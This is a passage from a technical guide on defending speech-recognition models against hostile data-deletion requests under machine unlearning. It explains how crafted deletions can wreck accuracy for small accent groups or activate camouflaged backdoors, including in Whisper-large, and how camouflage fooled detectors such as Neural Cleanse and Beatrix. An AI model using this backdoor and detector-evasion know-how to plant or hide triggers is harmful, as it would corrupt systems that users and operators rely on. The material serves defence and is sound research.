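The paper's introduction describes this growth as exponential. Its results section describes it as almost linear, which is much closer but still slightly overstates it. Across the four datasets, the attack needed 4.7 to 7.5 times as many images with nine shards as with one. The attack on a single CIFAR-10 picture needed only twice as many, 30 instead of 15.

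The protection is a bad trade on CIFAR-10, where the operator would give up 8.85 points of accuracy for all users, all the time, to make one attack take about six times as much effort. On MNIST, it lowers accuracy by less than a point. Slicing, where the provider saves checkpoints within each shard, adds little protection. With nine slices instead of one, the attacker needed about the same number of poisoned images and, on average, 27% more camouflage.

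A speech model's results could resemble those on either dataset, depending on how much data it has for each category. Bourtoule and colleagues found that using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 points even on simple tasks, which they attribute to each shard having fewer examples per class. In the regional project, nine shards would leave each model with about 440 recordings of "stop". That may well be enough, but fewer than three of them would come from the island.

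The accuracy loss is smaller with a pretrained base model. When Bourtoule and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-100, using ten shards lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The provider still has to run every input through every model, though. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off, in which more shards reduce the computation needed to forget data but increase the computation needed to use the model. A phone battery may not be able to power a wake-word detector that runs nine models all day.

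### Dividing speech data into shards

All of one contributor's recordings should go into the same shard, so that the project has to retrain only one model if that person leaves. Suppose a volunteer with 100 recordings leaves a project with 20 shards. If the project had assigned the recordings to shards at random, the expected share of shards containing at least one of them would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, and the project would probably have to retrain nearly every model.

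Keeping each account's data in one shard also means the account can influence only one model's vote. The provider should choose the shard at random, keep the choice secret, and put accounts that appear to be linked in the same shard. These measures are less effective against someone with many accounts that don't appear to be linked, because those accounts will be spread across most of the shards.

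Accents need the opposite treatment, up to a point. If all 12 islanders are in one of nine shards, the eight models trained without their accent can outvote the one trained on it. If the project spreads the islanders over all nine, most models learn the accent from a single person, and a few departures can mean retraining most of the system. Using fewer shards makes this easier to balance. With five, the project could put three islanders in each of four shards. If one of those four models then lost all its islanders, the other three would still be a majority. An attacker who ruined two of the four would remove that majority, so the smallest groups remain the easiest targets.

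Some evidence suggests that shards with little data are bad for rare categories. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) trained sharded text classifiers on only a portion of the data, with 5 shards and 16 slices. These classifiers did worse than sharded classifiers trained on all the data, and much worse than an ordinary model trained on the same portion. The paper's tentative explanation is that the sharded models overfitted each small slice.

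Two ways of reducing retraining could hurt small groups. Bourtoule and colleagues tried placing the people most likely to delete their data together in a few small shards. This reduced retraining and lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%, but they warn that it could make predictions less fair. If islanders are the most likely to leave, this method puts their data in a small shard that the others outvote. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) gives classes their own slices, so that removing a class doesn't affect every slice. This suits a company that plans to retire whole keywords, but it doesn't help someone who withdraws their recordings of many different words.

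Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes recovered 4.37 points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. It probably helps with accents too, because a model that handles the accent well should assign its answer a higher probability. But averaging also gives a compromised model more influence over the result. If two models give "stop" 55% and "start" 45%, and a backdoored third gives "start" 100%, a majority vote picks "stop", but averaging picks "start" with 63%.

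Transcription needs yet another method. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) points out that majority voting doesn't work for outputs that aren't class labels, and adds up the models' results for database queries instead. A speech provider could align the transcripts and vote on each word, but it would have to check how well this works for accents that only some of the models were trained on.

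### Why a retaining term is not enough

Operators who can't retrain will probably use gradient ascent with a retaining term, since it often works well on honest requests. Huang and colleagues used altered images to attack two versions of this method. One adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the other penalises the model for changing its predictions on that set. When the attacker had full access to the model, the largest drop in accuracy on retained images was between 89 and 97 points in all 16 combinations of version, dataset and request size, and was below 90 in only one.

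The likely reason is that these requests were so small that unlearning took a single step. With a retaining term, one step of size $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla \ell_f(\theta) - \eta \nabla \ell_r(\theta)$$

where $\ell_f$ is the model's ordinary loss on the forget set and $\ell_r$ is the retaining loss. Training has already made the loss on the retain set about as low as it will go, so $\nabla \ell_r(\theta)$ is close to zero. For the version that compares the model with its earlier self it should be exactly zero, because nothing has changed yet. A retaining term can therefore only repair damage after it has happened, and a single step leaves no time for that.

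Taking many small steps allows the retaining term to take effect, but only for the recordings it samples. Islanders contributed 0.6% of the regional project's recordings, so a random batch of 128 has a 46% chance of containing none of theirs. The operator should instead draw fixed numbers of retained recordings from each keyword and accent.

The sample should also include recordings that resemble the forgotten ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a side effect of unlearning in which a language model learns to treat words from the forget set as triggers and gives worse answers to harmless questions containing them. Similarly, a speech model that unlearns one customer's recordings might then do badly on anyone who uses the same headset. Including retained recordings made with that headset would help prevent this.

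### Limiting how much an update can change

An operator can also restrict the update. A limited search found no experiment that tested any of the following restrictions against an attacker, so they are supported only by reasoning and a few results with honest requests.

A smaller step size helps only if unlearning stops early enough. In the earlier two-feature example, one step on the crafted recording at a step size of 1 made the model miss "stop" from the second group. At a step size of 0.1, the first step leaves the weights at (2.25, 1.75), and the model still recognizes the word from both groups. By the fifth step, the weights are (4.21, −0.21), and the model misses the word from the second group.

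Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that is longer than a chosen bound $C$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Clipping removes the advantage of an example built to cause a huge step. The crafted recording's gradient is about 30 times as long as the honest one's, but with $C = 0.2$ its first step moves each weight by only 0.14. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so enough steps still do the damage. The operator should clip each recording's gradient separately, because if it clips only the combined gradient, one crafted recording can still determine the direction.

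*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* reports results for different clipping bounds, although with random deletions. In one set of influence-based runs on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the data deleted, accuracy rose from 52.0% with a bound of 5 to 86.0% with a bound of 1 and 94.0% with 0.5. In another set, with a twentieth deleted, tightening the bound from 1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 76.6%. With Fisher unlearning, which adds noise to the weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10% whatever the bound. So clipping can help a lot, but an operator can't assume that a tighter bound is always safer.

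A limit on the total change requires $\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert \le R$, however many steps the provider takes. In the two-feature example, the second group loses "stop" only when its weight falls from 2 to zero, so any $R$ below 2 protects it. Nobody knows the equivalent distance for one accent in a real speech model. A limit can also stop a legitimate deletion before it is complete, so an operator who reaches the limit should retrain for that request instead of reporting it as done.

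*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) clips either the gradients or the model's weights and adds noise. Its guarantees cover how well the data has been forgotten, but not whether the model stays accurate, least of all when the request is hostile.

The last option is to let the update change only some weights or layers, as *QR-Erase* does. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for masks, which limit an update to weights that can change without making the model less useful. Its method estimates from a batch of data which weights qualify, with a statistical guarantee that the choice is right for the whole dataset. As with the retaining term, a guarantee about the whole dataset gives little assurance about 12 islanders. And if the method uses the forget set to choose the layers, the person who chose the forget set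 has some influence over which layers change. Choosing the layers in advance, using honest requests, avoids this.

### Replacing deleted recordings with similar ones

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak) proposes "healing" the model by training it on data similar to what was deleted, and describes two strategies. With a general spare set, the provider keeps a random part of its data out of training. When someone deletes an example, the provider finds the most similar spare and, if it is similar enough, trains the model on it and removes it from the set. With the twins strategy, the provider finds a substitute for each example before anyone asks for a deletion, perhaps only for the examples that matter most or that people are most likely to withdraw.

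To test healing, they kept 30% of each dataset in reserve and unlearned 25 images of one class. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy to 66.8% with Fisher unlearning and 80.3% with the influence-based method, while the retrained reference model scored 91.0%. Three more passes of training raised accuracy to 91.4% for the Fisher model and 91.2% for the influence-based one.

The twins probably had little to do with this. After the longer repair, the best result came from the retained data plus twins in four of the six comparisons, and from the retained data alone in the other two. But each comparison included three or four ways of choosing twins and only one version without them, so even if the twins made no difference, a version with them would still be expected to give the best result between four and five times out of six.

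A harder test on MNIST removed the 25 images with the "worst" output scores. The influence-based method then left the model at 11.7% accuracy, compared with 90.2% when the 25 images came from one class. Twins did better than random spares after one pass of repair (74.7% against 65.7%) but worse after five (87.7% against 92.7%), and both were still well below the reference model's 98.7%.

Healing may also bring back some of what the provider was asked to remove. Jasiorski and colleagues concede that some properties of the deleted data return with the substitute, and that the unlearning may even be only "apparent", done to meet formal requirements. They didn't test whether the healed model still contained traces of the deleted examples. Further training can itself be risky, because *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that small changes to the weights were enough to reverse the forgetting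 after one common unlearning method for language models.

For speech models, whether relearning matters depends on what the model relearns. If a customer withdraws their recordings of "stop" and the provider trains on a stranger's instead, the model relearns the word, which it was never supposed to forget. If the substitutes come from the same customer, or from someone chosen because their voice is nearly identical, the model may also relearn the customer's voice. The provider should therefore match substitutes by word, accent and device, and never by voice.

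An attacker could exploit the search for similar recordings, because the spare recordings most like the deleted ones may well be others that the attacker contributed. The provider therefore has to exclude recordings from the requester and any linked accounts. Healing also does not remove a backdoor if the poisoned recordings are still in the retain set.

Holding back a reserve also leaves less data for training. The CIFAR-10 model trained without the reserved data scored 91.5%, against 95.3% for a model trained on all the data, although the two tests may not have used the same images. Holding back 30% of the islanders would remove about four of the 12 voices from training. Since ordinary training on the retain set did nearly as well, an operator should try that first and record new speakers where a category has become too small.

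### Processing requests in batches

Batching saves the most when retraining is sharded. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that $K$ deletions, spread at random over $S$ shards and processed together, require retraining on an expected

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

examples out of $N$. With 100,000 recordings in 20 shards, 20 deletions require about 64,000 if processed together and about 100,000 if processed one by one. For 60 deletions, the figures are about 95,000 and 300,000. By then the provider is retraining on almost everything, which fits their finding that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletions as shards. If each person's recordings are in one shard, $K$ is the number of people instead of the number of recordings, and the savings last much longer.

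With approximate methods, pooling deletion requests can either dilute a hostile request or enlarge its effect, as in the two-feature example. Ordinary gradient ascent dilutes it by averaging over the batch. Influence-based unlearning adds up the contributions of all the deleted examples, so a month of hostile requests becomes one large change. Pooling also avoids unlearning tiny sets alone, which is where chosen deletions did the most harm. But averaging weakens the honest deletions too, and the extra steps needed to finish them restore part of the attack's effect.

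Pooling requests also lets the operator compare accounts before acting, but customers who submit theirs early in the month wait longest for the model to unlearn their data.

The best compromise is probably to review the requests together but unlearn them in groups. The operator can keep linked accounts in the same group, leave any flagged requests until last, and save a checkpoint before processing each group. If a group causes unusual damage, the operator restores the checkpoint saved before it and carries out those deletions by retraining. This takes longer, but the customers in that group still get their deletion, and everyone else's is already done.

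Errors from approximate updates can add up over months, even when each one looks harmless. An operator who uses approximate updates should retrain from scratch at fixed intervals, perhaps once or twice a year, and start the next series of updates from the retrained model.

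## Testing the speech model after it has forgotten

An operator has to test every updated model before releasing it, however carefully it checked the requests and ran the unlearning. The first test, which takes the least effort, compares the model's accuracy in every speech category with the previous model's. The operator then compares the model with a retrained reference model, if training one is feasible, and tests it on words and voices close to the forgotten ones. Finally, the operator searches for backdoors.

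### Accuracy for every category

Suppose a model recognises 12 equally common keywords, each with 95% accuracy. If accuracy on one keyword falls to 65%, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, to 92.5%. A loss of 2.5 points on every keyword would give the same average, but customers would hardly notice it. The operator therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for each keyword, accent, language and device. It should also check some combinations, because "stop" may fail only for islanders.

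The operator should pay people to record the test set and never use their speech for training. If customers could contribute to the test set, an attacker could add recordings that hide the damage.

An operator that can retrain a reference model should train two or three, because training involves chance, and treat the differences between them as noise. An operator that can't retrain a large model could train a small one with and without the deleted data to estimate roughly how much performance drops when those recordings are missing. A model that matches the reference could still contain a hidden backdoor.

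### How many recordings each keyword needs

The operator needs fewer test recordings if it plays the same ones to both models. Both will get most of them right, and only the recordings on which they disagree show a change. Let $b$ be the share that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and $c$ the share where the reverse happened. The drop in accuracy is $d = b - c$, and each keyword needs roughly

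$$n \approx \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{b+c} + z_\beta\sqrt{b+c-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

recordings. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts, and $z_\beta$ on how many real drops it is willing to miss. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of 12 keywords, about 46% of harmless updates would fail somewhere. Dividing the 5% by 12 gives a risk of 1 in 240 per keyword, for which $z_\alpha$ is 2.64. To catch a real drop nine times out of ten, $z_\beta$ is 1.28.

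The table assumes that the old model gets 95% right and that $c$ is 1%.

| Drop to detect | Both models hear the same recordings | Each model hears different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 180 | About 275 per model |
| 3 points | About 850 | About 2,070 per model |

For 12 keywords, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 10,200 recordings (850 per keyword), or under three hours of one-second clips. It takes more if the models often disagree for harmless reasons. With $c$ at 3%, each keyword needs about 1,530 recordings.

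The formula also treats every recording as independent, which is roughly true if each comes from a different person. If each tester says the word ten times, and results from the same person are correlated at 0.2, the 850 becomes about 2,400. It is therefore better to record more people than to record the same people more often.

### Accents and languages with few speakers

The regional keyword project could never find 850 islanders to say "stop". It could pay eight islanders who aren't volunteers to record all 50 words, which gives 400 recordings. That may be enough to notice that the model has become worse for the accent as a whole, but not that it has stopped recognizing one word.

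Those 400 recordings come from only eight testers, so the project should also count how many of the eight now get less accurate results. If an update made no real difference, each tester's accuracy would be about equally likely to rise or fall (ignoring ties). All eight would then get worse by chance in about 1 in 256 updates, which just meets the limit of 1 in 240. With seven testers, the chance of all of them getting worse would be about 1 in 128, which exceeds the limit.

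Such a strict limit makes little sense for a group this small, because checking a false alarm takes an afternoon of listening to a few dozen recordings, while a missed failure could leave islanders without a working product. The project can accept more false alarms for small groups and have someone listen to every recording whose answer changed. It can also check the probability the model assigns to the correct word, because a fall from 90% to 60% is a warning sign even if the answer is still right.

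A test without failures proves little if it uses only a few recordings. If the old model got 30 island recordings right and the new model still does, the true loss could be as high as about 10%. This estimate comes from a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of recordings, so ruling out a loss of more than 3% takes about 100 recordings without a failure. In a rare language, having many words to score in each test sentence doesn't make up for having only a few speakers. If the operator has no suitable recordings for a group, it should list the group as untested instead of counting it as passed.

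### Words and voices close to the forgotten ones

Average accuracy on the retained data can hide larger losses on examples similar to the forgotten data. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) tested image models that had forgotten a whole class, focusing on the retained images whose internal features were closest to that class's average. Many unlearning methods kept high overall accuracy but lost more accuracy on the closest 2%, 5% and 10% of retained images.

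They also propose a measure of this damage that needs no retained data:

$$\text{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(\tilde p_{\text{old}}(x') \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}(x')\big)\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a forgotten example altered by at most $\varepsilon$, usually to move it towards another class. $p_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's set of probabilities for it, and $\tilde p_{\text{old}}$ is the old model's, with the forgotten class removed and the rest scaled up to add to 100%. $D$ measures how far apart the two sets are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many altered examples. Suppose the old model gave an altered "stop" 60% for "stop", 30% for "start" and 10% for "up". Removing "stop" and scaling up the rest gives 75% for "start" and 25% for "up". A new model that gives the same probabilities scores zero, and one that answers "left" scores badly.

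This measure suits a company that is retiring the word "stop". It would be misleading for ordinary deletion requests, because it would score the model higher for forgetting the word. For those requests, an operator could instead leave "stop" in and compare the new model with a retrained reference. Ha and colleagues tested the measure on pictures, including faces, so its usefulness for speech is unproven.

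A simpler speech test uses words that share sounds with the forgotten ones, such as "start" and "up" for "stop", and speakers who sound like the people who withdrew. An operator could copy the method Krčo and colleagues used to test their voice-triggered backdoors. For each actor, they chose 16 speakers with the most similar voices, 16 with the same accent, 16 of the same gender and 16 at random, and played 20 clips from each.

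The operator should look at individual people as well as groups. In the attack on Judi Dench's voice in Whisper-large, 22 of the 320 clips (about 7%) from speakers with her accent set off the backdoor. All 22 came from two speakers, and the recogniser failed on more than half of those two people's clips. Similarity between voices didn't fully explain who was affected, which is a good reason to include some randomly chosen speakers too.

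### Losses that add up

If the operator compares each model only with the previous one, an attacker can spread the damage over many updates. In the earlier example, twelve permitted losses of 2 points each took a keyword from 95% to 71%. The operator can prevent this by also requiring that no keyword fall more than 5 points below its accuracy at the first release. The third update in that example would then fail.

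A single comparison can miss a small drop in accuracy. With 850 recordings per keyword, the test would detect a 1-point drop only about one time in six. After three such drops, accuracy on the keyword is 3 points lower than in the first release, and a comparison with that release would detect the loss nearly nine times out of ten.

Keeping the first model for comparison is awkward because it was trained on recordings that people have since withdrawn. The operator can instead store that model's outputs for the test recordings and delete the model. If a tester withdraws, the operator drops that person's recordings from both sides of the comparison. The operator should keep the original outputs even after a full retraining, because resetting the baseline to each retrained model would hide how much performance has been lost over the years due to the missing data.

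### Searching for a backdoor

Detectors that reconstruct the trigger examine the finished model. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) describes the best-known one, Neural Cleanse. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer to clean inputs. Forcing a wrong answer normally takes a large pattern, so if one answer needs an unusually small one, the model probably has a backdoor.

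Detectors that perturb the input examine recordings as they arrive. STRIP, for example, mixes each recording with several clean ones. The model's answers vary when an ordinary "stop" is mixed with other words, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. A third kind of detector analyses internal activations. Beatrix, for instance, checks whether the features active for an input are correlated in the way normal for its class. Both STRIP and Beatrix need a triggered input to examine, and the operator usually has none before release, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in service.

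For hidden backdoors, whether the model is tested before or after deletion matters as much as the choice of detector. Camouflage defeated these three detectors when Alam and colleagues ran them before deletion. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor only when its score is 2 or above. On CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard trigger, that score fell from 2.12 with one camouflage image per poisoned image to 1.77 with three. Beatrix's score fell from 31.76 with one camouflage image to 7.01 with four, just below its threshold of 7.38.

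*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* found STRIP unreliable both before and after deletion, although one would expect detection to be easier after deletion, when the trigger works. After deletion, STRIP still produced similar results for clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, the model's predictions for triggered images varied more than they had before deletion, whereas STRIP detects triggers by finding predictions that vary less. The paper also tested fine-pruning, which repairs a model by removing neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. Fine-pruning weakened the active backdoor only after removing so many neurons that normal accuracy fell substantially.

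| Detector | Before deletion, on images | After deletion, on images | On speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (reconstructs the trigger) | Missed the backdoor when there was enough camouflage | No test found | No test found |
| STRIP (perturbs the input) | Missed it | Unreliable | Good on some triggers, weak on others |
| Beatrix (analyses activations) | Missed it when there was enough camouflage | No test found | No test found |

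"No test found" means that a limited search found none. The best speech evidence comes from *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested five input detectors on a speaker-identification model with seven ordinary backdoors. One detector, STRIP, had an average area under the curve of 0.90. It was nearly perfect on added tones and noises but scored only 0.76 when the trigger was a room's echo or an emotional tone of voice. Two other detectors designed for images were no better than guessing. One of them checks whether the model's answer stays the same as the input is made stronger, but the speech model first adjusted every recording to the same level, which cancelled the change.

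Their own detector, STEP, averaged 0.98. It mixes each recording with other speech, as STRIP does, and separately alters the recording with noise, echo, filtering or a change of speed. The model should still recognize a clean "stop" after the second treatment, but a delicate trigger often no longer works. STEP learns from clean recordings how often the model's answers normally change under each treatment, then flags any recording whose answers change unusually often or unusually rarely. It needs only the model's answers, but must query the model 26 times per recording. On keyword models it averaged between 0.92 and 0.98, and it caught every successful attack in a small test with triggers played through a loudspeaker.

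These results probably overstate how well STEP would defend against deletion attacks. The models had learned from data in which 20% of the recordings were poisoned, far more than most contributors could supply, and the tests didn't involve unlearning. When STEP is set so that its miss rate equals its false alarm rate, both average 4.5%. At that rate, a service that handles a million commands a day would get about 45,000 false alarms. Wang and colleagues didn't test transcription, where they would need to compare whole sentences instead of single answers. *SpeechGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for speech recognition models that also works while the model is in use.

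Some triggers are hard to find with any of these detectors. A search for a small added pattern may miss a trigger that is an accent or a voice. If an attack spreads its signal over several classes, as the one in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* does, there may be no single answer that stands out. Krčo and colleagues found that the target's identity dominated the recogniser's last encoder layer after their two-stage training, which an audit of activations might detect. With one-stage training, the backdoor worked about as often, but the target's identity didn't dominate that layer.

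The operator may be able to find signs of a backdoor with less work by playing the deleted recordings to the new model before erasing them. Camouflage samples often contain the trigger, so a model with an active backdoor could give the attacker's answer to many of them. If a retrained model labels recordings of many different words as "start", it may have a backdoor. The results are harder to interpret after approximate unlearning, which may cause errors on deleted recordings even without a backdoor. The latest attacks also alter their camouflage samples further, which might stop them from activating the backdoor. Nobody seems to have tried this check on speech.

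The operator should also keep the scan results for every release, so that a later investigation doesn't depend on the current model alone. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* warns that an attacker can delete the key samples just before an audit, after which the model behaves normally.

### After a failed test

The operator should first hold the release of the failing model. The previous model can stay in service briefly, but it retains what it learned from recordings that people have asked to delete. If the failing model is already public, restoring the old one undoes those deletions, including those that honest customers requested in the same batch. That may be justified for a few days if a machine no longer responds to "stop", but the operator still needs a replacement before the legal deadline.

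To find the requests responsible, the operator goes back to the checkpoint saved before the batch and repeats the unlearning on subsets. If one of 16 groups of requests did all the damage, halving the candidates each time finds it in four runs. Halving can fail with a hidden backdoor, because deleting only half of the camouflage may have little effect. Leaving out one group at a time takes 16 runs but is more likely to show which groups matter.

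The operator also needs a control, such as unlearning an equal number of recordings of the same word from other customers. If that harms the model as much, the unlearning method is causing the damage, and the requesters may have done nothing unusual.

The safest replacement is a model retrained without the deleted recordings or any remaining suspect ones. The suspect recordings could still contain poison, and the deleted ones have to stay out to honor valid deletion requests. Removing suspect recordings can make the model less accurate on an accent with few recordings, so the operator should test that accent again and replace the lost recordings if possible.

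### An incident from test to decision

Suppose a company's hotel-room controls respond to 12 commands, and the company tests each command with 850 recordings. In one month, customers delete 6,000 recordings, and the company makes the model unlearn them in eight groups, using gradient ascent with a retaining term.

Overall accuracy falls from 95.0% to 92.5%. It barely changes for eleven commands but falls from 95% to 65% for "off". The new model fails on 262 recordings of "off" that the old one got right, and gets right only 7 that the old one got wrong. That difference is too large to be chance, so the company holds the release. The oldest request is nine days old, which leaves about three weeks before the deadline.

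The model is small enough to retrain overnight, so the company retrains it without the 6,000 recordings as a reference. The reference model gets 93% on "off", so the missing data accounts for 2 of the 30 points lost and the unlearning method for the other 28. The company then repeats the unlearning eight times, leaving out a different group of recordings each time. Accuracy on "off" recovers only when it leaves out group five, rising to 94%. That group comes from 90 accounts opened in the same fortnight, and 1,500 of its 1,800 recordings are of "off".

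As a control, the company makes the model unlearn 1,500 recordings of "off" from other customers, and accuracy falls to 72%. Any request to unlearn that many recordings of "off" would therefore have caused most of the damage. The accounts look suspicious, but the company can't show that their owners meant harm.

The 90 accounts still have 2,000 recordings in the training set. The company excludes those as well and retrains again, and the new model scores 92.6% on "off". It recognises 91% of the deleted recordings from group five, and its errors are spread over several words. A search for small triggers finds none. These results don't prove that there is no backdoor, but they give no reason to wait. The model scored 96% on "off" at the first release, so the total loss of 3.4 points is within the company's limit of 5.

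It releases the retrained model 20 days after the oldest deletion request, completes every deletion, and pays 200 new people to record "off". From then on, it retrains the model monthly to handle deletions.
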